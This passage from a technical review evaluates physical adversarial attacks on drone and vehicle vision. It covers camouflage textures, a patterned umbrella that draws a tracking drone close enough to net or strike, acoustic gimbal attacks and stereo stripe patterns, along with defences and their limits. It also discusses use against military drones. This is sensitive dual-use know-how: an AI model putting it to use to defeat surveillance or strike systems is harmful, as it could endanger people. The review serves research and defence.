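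An attacker can prepare for blur by making the pattern smoother, but too much smoothing weakens the attack. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips computed with no smoothness penalty reduced objectness by 33%. The reduction was 81% with a moderate penalty but only 47% with a very strong one, because the pattern became almost uniform.

The camera then adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness. Woo and Lee cite 2024 work by Hui Wei and colleagues, who found that differences between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works. Video compression follows, and common formats store colour at half the horizontal and vertical resolution of brightness. Patterns that depend on small differences in hue are therefore likely to lose detail before patterns of light and dark. The videos from Du's and Hartnett's teams would include these losses, but neither team measured them separately.

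### Textures that cover the whole vehicle

Covering an entire vehicle gives the attacker more area and puts a pattern on every side. Researchers wrap a flat image around a 3D model of the vehicle, render the model from many viewpoints and use the detector's gradients to adjust the image. Athalye and colleagues used a similar method for their solid objects.

*FCA* (2021) used this method for full-coverage camouflage, but its renderer could not reproduce complex light and shadow. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) added a network that learns how sunlight and fog change the car's appearance. Its method, RAUCA, computed a texture from 32,768 simulated images covering 16 combinations of sun height and fog. The attacker knew only one of the six test detectors, YOLOv3.

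The same paper compared several earlier textures in the driving simulator CARLA. Averaged over the six detectors, average precision was 0.75 for a normal car, 0.45 for the FCA texture and 0.22 for the texture from *ACTIVE* (2023). But the simulated camera is often close to the car. In one *ACTIVE* dataset, it was 5 metres away and pitched at 15 degrees, which is more like a view from a roadside than from a surveillance drone.

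In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) tested published textures under a wider range of simulated conditions. They used the detector DETR, which had not been used to compute the published textures. They also tested a texture of their own, computed with full knowledge of DETR. The table gives mAP for a single car model. The first column of results is an average over nine kinds of light and weather, and the other columns are for a moving camera at noon in clear weather.

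| Texture | Fixed camera | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random colours | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU, a tiled pattern from 2019 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Computed on DETR | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Random colours, used as a control, lowered mAP to 0.10 at dusk and to zero at night, so unfamiliar paint alone can be enough to hide a simulated car in poor light. On the flyover, they worked better than every computed texture except RAUCA. The texture computed on DETR hid the car completely from the fixed elevated camera in all nine conditions, but was hardly better than normal paint in the wide orbit. Success from one viewpoint therefore does not reliably predict success against a moving drone, even when the attacker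 knows the detector.

Most physical tests of these textures use scale models. The RAUCA researchers stuck printed textures on 1:12 models of an Audi E-Tron and photographed each design 576 times in different places and lighting. *CNCA* (2024) also used 1:12 models of this car, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a simpler test in which researchers printed a picture of the camouflaged car, cut out the texture and applied it to a toy.

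A 1:12 model of a 4.9-metre car is about 41 centimetres long, and photographing it from 2 metres away corresponds to viewing the real car from 24 metres. The photograph includes the effects of ink and a real camera, but it doesn't reproduce the sheen of full-size bodywork, the air between a drone and its target, or the drone's motion.

Full-size tests of whole-vehicle textures are rare. Fang and colleagues report that their repainted cars also fooled detectors in the physical world, but their method edits photographs and doesn't model a car's shape or materials. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns made from a fixed palette, closer to ordinary military camouflage, and explicitly does not claim that they work physically.

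*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted textures were highly effective in synthetic overhead images, but textures that would be easier to apply were less effective. Combining the easier textures with changes to the vehicle's shape made them nearly as effective as the unrestricted ones, but would also mean more work for the crew.

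### How large the gap is

The physical trials with overhead cameras measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single figure. In the table, the percentages for Du and colleagues are reductions in objectness, and those for Shrestha and colleagues are success rates.

| Trial | Attacker's knowledge | Distance | Physical sample | Digital result | Physical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
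| Du and colleagues, roof, street | detector and scene | 40 m | 2 cars | 71% | 66–80% |
| Du and colleagues, strips, street | detector and scene | 40 m | 2 cars | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Du and colleagues, roof, car park | detector and scene | 60 m | 3 cars | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | detector known in some tests | mostly 122 m | 1 Jeep, 22 videos | mAP cut from 0.71 to 0.14 in one test | no effect in any frame |
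| Shrestha and colleagues | detector | equivalent to 21–49 m | 2 scale models, 21 pairs | 12% | 0%, upper bound 13% |

Printing did not measurably weaken the roof patch on the street, although the digital test covered many cars and the physical test only two. In the car park, the same type of patch lost about two-fifths of its effect when printed, averaged over the three cars, and the strips lost about half. The patches on the Jeep lost all of their effect.

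The literature can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's trial as evidence that patches transfer to the physical world and Woo and Lee's paper as independent evidence of a gap, but the two cited works use the same physical measurements.

Two causes of the gap have become easier to control. An attacker who knows the camera's height can compute the patch at its real size, as Du and colleagues did. The attacker can also restrict the patch to colours measured from the printer's output. Simulators have also improved, partly because their digital results exaggerate attacks less. Phute and colleagues point out that software which pastes a pattern onto finished images can misplace it by a few pixels from frame to frame and so overstate the attack's effect. Their system renders the pattern as part of the scene.

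Distance and viewing angle remain serious obstacles. None of these aerial trials showed a printed patch working from more than 60 metres away, or against a detector that the attacker did not know. None included a printed random pattern on the same vehicles for comparison, so even the strongest outdoor result can't show exactly how much of the effect came from computing the pattern.

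## Trials on drones and ground vehicles in motion

In the outdoor trials described so far, researchers filmed first and ran the detector afterwards, so its errors could not affect steering. In a closed loop, where the output steers the vehicle, the vehicle can usually correct a single error at the next frame, but repeated small errors in the same direction can take it far off course.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres a second and processes 20 frames a second. If its heading is wrong by 10 degrees in one frame, it drifts about 9 centimetres sideways before the next frame corrects it. A heading error of 1 degree in every frame moves it 1.7 metres sideways in ten seconds, about half the width of a traffic lane.

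### From missed detections to wrong turns

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive through a junction without stopping. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then simulated a car with the same miss rates, a tracker, a route planner and brakes.

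The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2%, but the car still stopped every time, at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLOv2, found no signs even without an attack. By the same calculation, it missed 66.4% of unaltered signs, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Another attack, on YOLOv3, was weak at the distance where a car would need to brake. A car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time. The simulation may slightly understate the danger because it dropped detections at random, while real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes it harder for a tracker to compensate.

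Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size during the approach and the car's braking distance. As a result, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by around 70 percentage points.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, diverted a simulated self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choice by causing steady steering errors. A second car drove about 12 metres ahead with a screen on its back. The screen showed one of five patterns at a time, each computed to make the following car steer at a certain angle. A rear-facing camera measured the response, which software used to pick the next pattern.

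Because of this feedback, the attack could succeed even when individual patterns failed. The follower's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three-quarters of the switches, but the follower reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving networks. Across both networks, the attack succeeded less often on longer routes, in 20 of 26 runs with three junctions compared with 25 of 26 with one. Heavy rain and a reflection from low sun also caused it to fail in some tests.

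Sun and colleagues report no simulated runs with a blank or random screen, so part of the diversion could come from a tendency to follow the car in front. Their physical test used small indoor cars and a phone as the screen. In one room, the "left" pattern turned the follower's wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees and the "right" pattern by 13.1 degrees, compared with 1.4 degrees without a pattern.

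### A drone that flies too close

FlyTrap, an attack from the University of California, Irvine, causes a steady error in a drone's distance from the person it is following. The person opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone moves closer because the bounding box has shrunk. Xie and colleagues chose to pull the drone in rather than make the tracker lose its target, because an operator can reselect a lost target. If the drone comes close enough, an attacker can net or strike it, which is harder to undo.

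By the formula used earlier for vehicles, a person *s* metres tall at a distance of *d* metres is *f* × *s* / *d* pixels tall. A drone told to hold 10 metres stores the height of the box at that distance, *f* × *s* / 10, and moves until the current box matches it. If the tracker reports only 60% of the true height, the drone stops when

0.6 × *f* × *s* / *d* = *f* × *s* / 10

which gives *d* = 6 metres. In general, the drone settles at the original distance multiplied by the fraction of the height that the tracker reports.

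That fraction refers to length, but FlyTrap's digital tests measure the area of the box. A box with half the area has sides 71% as long, so it would bring the drone from 10 metres away to 7.1 metres. The paper says that halving the area halves the distance, but this doesn't follow from its proof.

The umbrella's size also affects the drone's distance. If a person 1.7 metres tall hides behind an umbrella 1 metre across and the tracker draws its box around the whole umbrella, the drone settles at about 5.9 metres, even without the pattern shrinking the box further.

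If the pattern shrinks the tracker's box by a constant fraction, the drone stops partway. To bring it all the way in, Xie and colleagues rendered the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimised a single pattern to keep the box small enough at each one. The resulting pattern is nested, so as the drone approaches, its camera resolves finer detail, the tracker locks onto a smaller region, and the drone moves forward again.

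In digital tests on four trackers, the progressive pattern scored 53.6%, averaged over a range of limits on box size and confidence. An optimised pattern without the progressive design scored 33.9%, slightly less than the 36.0% for a printed photograph of the person. With a different person in a different place, the photograph's score fell to 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the progressive pattern. An attacker would therefore gain most from optimisation when the scene is unknown in advance.

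The paper's best-known result is a 100% success rate against a drone that the team built and ran with trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size. This tests the camera, the printed pattern and the tracker together, but not the effects of wind, vibration or the flight controller's speed limits.

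The team tried seven starting distances from 6 to 12 metres and counted an attack as successful if the drone came within 9 metres for a net gun, 6 for an attack with a projector or 0.5 for a collision. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven already met the 9-metre criterion before the umbrella opened. The collision results are more informative. From every starting distance, both progressive patterns brought the drone within 0.5 metres, while none of the four ordinary patterns ever did.

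Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

These results are stronger evidence than the 100% figure because they come from real closed-loop flights against unknown software. But the samples are small, and six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The two drones that collided also started only 2 metres away.

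Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern came from MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, without the progressive design, and it looks like a small standing person. The drones' trackers may have followed it as they would follow a picture of a person, which would make the umbrella closer to a decoy than to an adversarial example. The paper reports no flights with a photograph of a person printed on the umbrella, which would have helped to settle this. An umbrella without the pattern probably wouldn't have had the same effect, because in recorded video the open-source trackers mostly kept working when the person held an ordinary one.

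The attack worked at up to 20 metres, the distance covered by the training footage and roughly the limit at which typical consumer drones can follow a person. Some patterns still shrank the box at 30 or 40 metres, but those measurements came from a 4K phone camera, not a drone in flight. The umbrella must also face the drone. The patterns were optimised for misalignment of up to 5 degrees in each direction, and in simulation the success rate fell gradually as the angle grew.

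Xie and colleagues also added constraints meant to get the pattern past checks that compare successive frames, which belong with the defences discussed later.

### Posters and flying patches

Earlier attacks on trackers mostly tried to separate the tracker's bounding box from the target. In *Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019), a person walks past a poster and the box stays on the poster. The tracker, GOTURN, searches a region twice as wide and high as the last box and estimates where the target has moved within it. That region may contain only part of the poster, so each part must be able to fool the tracker.

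Wiyatno and Xu computed the textures with full knowledge of the tracker, using simulated scenes with varying people, lighting and camera positions. They measured how much less the tracker's box overlapped the target across a whole sequence than it did with an ordinary poster in the same place, so a slightly misplaced box in one frame would barely affect the result. They report that the textures made in simulation also confused real tracking systems for cameras and robots.

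The target still has to pass in front of the poster, which limits the poster's use outdoors. Xie and colleagues point out that other methods have similar problems, since sheets of paper are barely visible from the air and a projector needs a flat surface nearby and suitable light.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, used a second drone to carry patches into the target drone's view. The target was a palm-sized Crazyflie running PULP-Frontnet, a network that estimates a person's position from a 160 by 96 pixel image so that the drone can follow them. The attackers knew the network's weights. They computed two patches and the image positions where each would produce a chosen false estimate. The second drone then moved so that the patch for the desired estimate appeared at its computed position.

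The goal was to make the victim fly along a smooth curve within a band 1 metre wide. These are its average distances from that curve:

| In the flight space | Average error | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The patches reduced the error by only 10 centimetres when no person was present. The error was lowest with both the patches and a person present, but that result can't be credited to the patches alone. Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person distracted the victim drone in the second half of the flight and happened to walk along a path that lowered the error. They attribute the large errors to drag from the patch, which limited the attacking drone's speed. The flights show that a patch can draw this drone away from a person, but not that it can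 steer the drone precisely.

Small drones often run a quantised network, whose weights have been rounded to save memory and computation. The same study compared patches computed on the original network with patches computed on the quantised one, testing both on the quantised network. With one optimisation method, the error was four times as large for the patch computed on the original network. With another method, the difference was only about 13%. An attacker who has the original network but not the quantised version may therefore lose a good deal of accuracy, depending on the method.

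Hanfeld and colleagues also describe 2022 work by Nemcovsky and colleagues in which fixed patches disrupted visual odometry, the estimation of a vehicle's movement from its camera images. This attack affects navigation even when the vehicle is not following anything.

### Sound against a stabilised camera

Many drones carry their camera in a gimbal, a mount that keeps the image steady. A sensor measures rotation, and motors turn the camera the opposite way to cancel it. Some sounds make the sensor vibrate and register rotation that isn't happening, so the motors swing the camera when it should stay still. *Banshee* uses this effect to change which object a drone follows. If the camera swings so that a second person appears where the first should be, the tracker may follow the second person instead.

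In simulation, the attack made five trackers switch targets in 75.0% of runs and either switch or lose the target in 93.6%. Strong wind alone made one tracker fail in 75% of runs, so a lost target is weak evidence of an attack. Switching is stronger evidence because it happened in at most 18% of runs without sound. Trackers that compare appearance switched more often than those that rely on motion because they tended to follow the wrong person rather than no one.

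The attack's success rate averaged 95.5% across 11 physical test conditions, again counting both switches and losses. In ten of these conditions, the drone was on a bench. In the only flight condition, it hovered about 5 metres up and used its manufacturer's tracker. The attack switched the target in 60% of the flight trials and disrupted tracking in 80%.

For the flight test, the researchers attached a sound-producing device to the gimbal housing, which requires prior access to the drone. The non-contact bench tests used a speaker about 10 centimetres away. Sound pressure in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so the same speaker would deliver about one-hundredth of the pressure at 10 metres. The paper suggests that specialised emitters could work from farther away but doesn't test them. It therefore shows that a commercial drone has this weakness, but not that someone on the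 ground can exploit it as the drone flies past.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Some ground vehicles and drones avoid obstacles by measuring distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The same point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity, gets smaller with distance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains how depth follows from it:

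depth = *b* × *f* / disparity

where *b* is the spacing between the cameras and *f* is the focal length in pixels.

The software has to match each point in one image to the same point in the other, and a repeated pattern produces several good matches. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, the focal length *f* is 1,000 pixels and a striped wall is 10 metres away. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifting one image by 20 or 40 pixels lines them up equally well, but would put the wall at 15 or 7.5 metres.

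As the vehicle approaches, the stripes in the image and the correct disparity grow at the same rate, so the false distances remain 1.5 and 0.75 times the true distance. If the software keeps making the same wrong match, averaging over more frames won't remove the error.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the car closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary fences can cause the same kind of error, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

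The university's announcement gives no success rates, distances or speeds, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. It says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to produce the effect. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a pattern inside a small patch barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The attack worked only after the researchers added gaps between the repeats. The two findings are compatible if the layout of a small pattern matters, but not every striped object will mislead every system.

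Other researchers have attacked stereo depth estimation. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole car in a computed texture that makes the depth network blend the car into the background. The texture had little effect unless the optimisation kept it consistent between the two cameras' views. The study includes system tests with Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. An older attack, *DoubleStar*, uses light and lens flare to create a false obstacle in the depth estimate.

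In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), an unmanned ground vehicle approached two printed patches from 10 metres to 2 metres away, recording about 144 image pairs per test. The images include real changes of scale and viewpoint, but the tests were not closed-loop because they measured depth errors, not whether those errors would have made the vehicle brake or turn.

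### How military vehicles differ

None of these trials used a military vehicle, and the differences could either weaken or strengthen an attack.

Range is the clearest obstacle. In the wide-angle drone camera described earlier, an umbrella 1 metre across is about 59 pixels wide at 12 metres and 1 pixel wide at 500 metres. With a 10-degree telephoto lens, it is about 15 pixels wide at 500 metres. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a powerful zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, so a pattern could still be visible at long range. But nobody has shown that the umbrella works through such a lens. The Ukrainian interceptor operators mentioned earlier confirm targets from up to 2 kilometres away, a hundred times FlyTrap's tested range.

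The effect of an attack also depends on how the vehicle uses the bounding box. FlyTrap could draw in a surveillance drone that keeps its distance, if the drone estimates that distance from the size of the box. A strike drone is already flying towards its target, so drawing it closer achieves nothing. The SCOUT interceptor steers by the position of the box's centre, not its size, so an attacker would have to move the box sideways or up and down.

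Many military aircraft carry thermal cameras, which record heat. A pattern made of coloured ink may be nearly invisible to them unless the inks also differ in temperature or in how they emit heat. A laser rangefinder measures distance directly, so a shrunken box or a false stereo match would not change its reading. Stereo cameras mounted close together are mainly useful at short range. With the pair in the example above, an object 100 metres away has a disparity of 3 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance to 75 or 150 metres. The stripe attack therefore mainly threatens obstacle avoidance.

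An operator watching the video could notice that the tracking box is on the wrong object and select the target again, as the owner of a consumer drone can. But this requires a working video link, which jamming may already have cut by the time the tracker takes over.

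## Tests of defences that examine one image at a time

When no operator can step in, the drone's software has to withstand the attack. The simplest defences work on each frame separately. Some change how the detector is trained, some clean the image before detection, and some run the detector many times on partly covered copies of it.

*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) sorts current methods into cleaning the input, training on adversarial examples, detecting the perturbation, changing the network's design, combining several detectors, and certified defences, which come with a proof. It finds that none works against every attack. The review covers only faint perturbations spread over the whole image and excludes patches, so evidence on painted or printed patterns must come from other studies.

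### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training shows the network altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use and E is the average over the training images. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the software runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The finished network is suitable for a drone because it runs as fast as an ordinary one.

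A detector has several losses that an attack can target. The review describes a method called MTD that makes two altered copies of each training image, one to raise the class loss and one to raise the box-position loss, and trains on the copy with the higher total loss. A later version adds a third copy to raise the objectness loss.

These methods make detectors more resistant to faint perturbations, but usually less accurate on clean images. RobustDet was designed to reduce this loss of accuracy, but its mAP still fell by 2% on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, and by 5% to 6% on COCO. It also did badly against weak attacks of two or three steps. According to the review, adversarial training generally does not account for attack strength.

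Adversarial training also needs a lot of labelled data, which a military user may not have for a new area or camera. *ARMOR* tried it on 780 images of a street filmed from above, but left out the figures because training was unstable and the results were poor in every test.

Their own method, also called ARMOR, uses patches of random pixels instead of computed ones. It places them on the cars in the training images and paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, so that the network can't rely on the background. When the background returned, a network trained this way reported cars that weren't there, and its average precision on clean images fell to 0.64. A final round of training that mixed in ordinary images brought it back to 1.00.

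The researchers tested ARMOR and several other defences on another 63 images from the same street footage, which Du and colleagues filmed for their patch trial. The table shows the average objectness score of the cars. Detectors usually discard boxes that score below 0.50.

| Defence | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed with more knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
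| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| SHIELD (JPEG compression) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14–0.30 |
| PAD (patch removal) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The attacks in the last column did not test every defence equally. For SHIELD and PAD, the attacker computed the patch on the fine-tuned detector without the cleaning step, so an attacker who included that step might do better still. For ARMOR, the attacker computed the patches on the defence's own weights. When the researchers varied that attack, the most effective version lowered the score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

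On drone footage of a car park, ARMOR scored 0.71 against an informed attacker, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also detected cars carrying printed patches that the other models missed, though the attacker in that trial knew nothing of the defence. These results are good evidence that changes to training that take little compute can help at a site the defender has already photographed, but weaker evidence that they would help a drone flying over new ground.

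### Compression, smoothing and diffusion models

Cleaning leaves the detector unchanged and tries to destroy the adversarial pattern before the image reaches it. JPEG compression, for example, removes fine detail. This works well on random patches, which contain a lot of fine detail, but the attackers in these tests use the total-variation penalty to produce broad, smooth shapes. A patch that still works when the camera is far away usually still works after compression, which explains why SHIELD raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.42.

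Local gradient smoothing (LGS) flattens only the areas where pixel values change abruptly. Other image-cleaning defences use generative models, which learn what normal images look like. DIFFender finds regions that look out of place using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures in small steps.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared single-image defences on photographs of people. They computed 94 patches using full knowledge of 11 detectors, but did not design the patches in this first comparison to get past the defences. The scores are average precision for people, in per cent, and the worst case is the lowest score for any patch and detector.

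| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 31 | – |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56 | 12 |
| SAC | network trained to outline patches | 61 | 21 |
| LGS | abrupt changes in pixel values | 72 | 30 |
| NAPGuard | detector trained on patches | 76 | 47 |
| PAD | regions unlike their surroundings | 76 | 41 |
| NutNet | generative model | 77 | 56 |

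Newer and more elaborate methods don't always perform better. LGS, which dates from 2019, beat the diffusion model by 15 points. Finding the patch accurately isn't enough to ensure detection. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but NutNet left the fewest people undetected despite being only average at outlining patches. In an example from the *ARMOR* tests, PAD masked the patch on one of two cars, but the detector still missed that car.

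PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 600 metres in that time.

### A cleaning step built for drones

*Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) describes an image cleaner small enough to run on board an aircraft. The researchers, at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, started from the premise that a patch misleads the detector with its pattern and also covers part of the vehicle.

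The tests used VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs, and seven compact detectors with 7 to 21 million weights. Each patch filled 20% of the vehicle's bounding box, and the attacker knew the detector and its training data. Computed patches hid 84% of the vehicles the detectors had found before. Plain grey patches of the same size hid 53% and random ones 55%, so covering the vehicle accounted for well over half of the effect.

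Blacking out the patch therefore wouldn't be enough, so Pathak and colleagues tried to restore the image of the vehicle underneath. They pasted pictures of textures, such as woven or spotted surfaces, onto the vehicles in ordinary drone images. They then trained a small network to turn each altered image back into the original, penalising the squared error at every pixel. Training used no adversarial patches and none of the detectors, so the operator can put the network in front of any detector without retraining it.

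With the cleaner in place, computed patches hid 59% of vehicles instead of 84%. The success rate of grey patches fell by about 13% in relative terms, to roughly 46%, and that of random patches by about 21%, to roughly 43%. A network of the same design that only masked the patches was not enough. The restoring network has 1.2 million weights and added about 4% to the processing time per image without special optimisation.

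That is a real improvement with very little downside, but a computed patch still works slightly better against the defended detector than a sheet of grey card does against an undefended one. Pathak and colleagues also warn that patterns unlike the training textures will probably get through. The attacker in their tests knew the detector but didn't optimise the patch against the cleaner, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain against an attacker who did.

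Their physical test used toy cars at one-fiftieth scale, photographed from 1 to 6 feet (0.3 to 1.8 metres), equivalent to about 15 to 90 metres at full scale. They fine-tuned a detector on about a hundred pictures and showed an image in which a printed patch hid a car from the detector until the cleaner processed the image. They present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

### Patches the defender has never seen

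A defender could also simply detect that an image contains a patch, without trying to counter it. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested how well software can do this, including with patches it has not seen before. They put ten published patches on photographs from COCO and ImageNet, another large public collection. A standard image network turned each photograph into a list of features, and a simple classifier sorted the lists into "clean" and "patched".

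Kumar and Agarwal found that the classifier was correct about 99% of the time when it was tested on the same patch it had trained on. They then trained it on one patch and tested it on the other nine. The best combination, which used a transformer to extract the features, averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. On COCO, accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Adding random noise to the test images, as a poor sensor might, lowered the averages by another 5 or 6 points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the 99% figure can create a false sense of security.

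Even 80% is hard to use in flight. If a fifth of clean frames set off the alarm, there would be nearly ten false alarms every second at SCOUT's rate of 48 frames per second.

The study also reports that noise makes patches much more damaging. YOLOv11's mAP on COCO fell from 45.7% to 41.5% with a patch and to 25.5% with a patch and noise. But the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so most of the second drop could come from the noise itself. The patches were also computed for image classifiers, not detectors. Still, the result shows that a detector facing a patch in noisy images may perform far worse than a test on clean photographs suggests.

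### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change its answer on a given image. The best-known method for image classifiers makes copies of the image, each with a different part covered, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a second round of masks to determine which copy to trust.

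Take an image that is a single row of ten blocks and shows a truck. The attacker may alter any two neighbouring blocks. The defender uses three masks, each four blocks wide:

- mask A covers blocks 1 to 4
- mask B covers blocks 4 to 7
- mask C covers blocks 7 to 10

Wherever the patch goes, one mask covers all of it. This requires masks at least *p* + *s* − 1 blocks wide, where *p* is the width of the largest patch and *s* is the distance from one mask to the next. Here the minimum is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 blocks.

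Suppose the patch is on blocks 5 and 6 and makes the classifier output "field". The patch is still visible under masks A and C, so the output is "field" both times. Mask B hides the patch, and the output is "truck". A simple vote would wrongly give "field".

The defence instead checks the minority prediction by keeping mask B in place and adding each mask in turn. Because mask B already covers the patch, the classifier outputs "truck" every time, and the defence accepts that prediction.

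Suppose the attacker makes the model answer "field" only under mask A, while masks B and C give "truck". The defence keeps mask A and adds the others. Mask B removes the patch, so the answer changes to "truck". Because the answers disagree, the defence rejects "field" and returns the majority answer, "truck".

The proof requires the classifier to recognise the truck in the clean image under every pair of masks. In this example that means six checks, three with a single mask and three with two different masks. This is demanding, because masks A and C together leave only blocks 5 and 6 visible. If the classifier is right in all six checks, no two-block patch can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

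On ImageNet, the method classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and could certify 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. With 36 masks, it usually has to run the classifier 36 times on a clean image, and the worst case takes 1,296 runs.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy in the same test with a single round of masks. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, but the method uses many more masks. By the paper's formula, the settings for a 2% patch need 1,176. The masks are arranged so that exactly six cover any patch, and the method accepts a label that appears exactly six times. An attacker who controls the answers from the other masks could apparently give a wrong label six votes too, so the certified figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

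Some certified methods guarantee only that an attack will raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends that guarantee to images that earlier methods could not cover, such as those the model misclassifies without an attack. An alarm is useful if an operator can take over. On a drone without a link to an operator, an attacker could trigger the alarm to stop the software from acting.

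### Certificates for detectors

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted masking to detectors. The method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the full image. The software then merges duplicate boxes. The method requires no information about the patch's size or shape.

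On PASCAL VOC, the method reduced average precision on clean images only from 94.3% to 92.9%. Its guarantee depended heavily on where the patch was. With a patch covering 1% of the image, the method could guarantee detection of 58.9% of objects if the patch was far away, 46.7% if it was close and 18.0% if it could lie on the object, as a pattern painted on a roof would. On COCO, the last figure was 15.5%.

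The guarantee is also limited. An object counts as found if a box with the right label overlaps any part of it. The guarantee covers one patch that hides an object, but not several patches or a pattern that creates false objects. A texture over the whole vehicle leaves no clean part to detect, and a faint perturbation over the whole frame remains in the unmasked part of any image. A separate certified method for faint perturbations averages the detector's output over noisy copies of each image, about 2,000 per image according to the 2025 review.

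The check needs the true label, so researchers can run it only on labelled test images. The certified percentage is an estimate for similar images, and the proof does not show that a particular frame in flight is safe.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many published defences did well in their first tests because those tests used patches made for an undefended model. An adaptive attack includes the defence when optimising the patch. If the software smooths areas of abrupt colour change, the attacker applies that smoothing to every trial patch before running the detector, and the optimiser moves towards patterns with gradual colour changes, which the smoothing does not remove.

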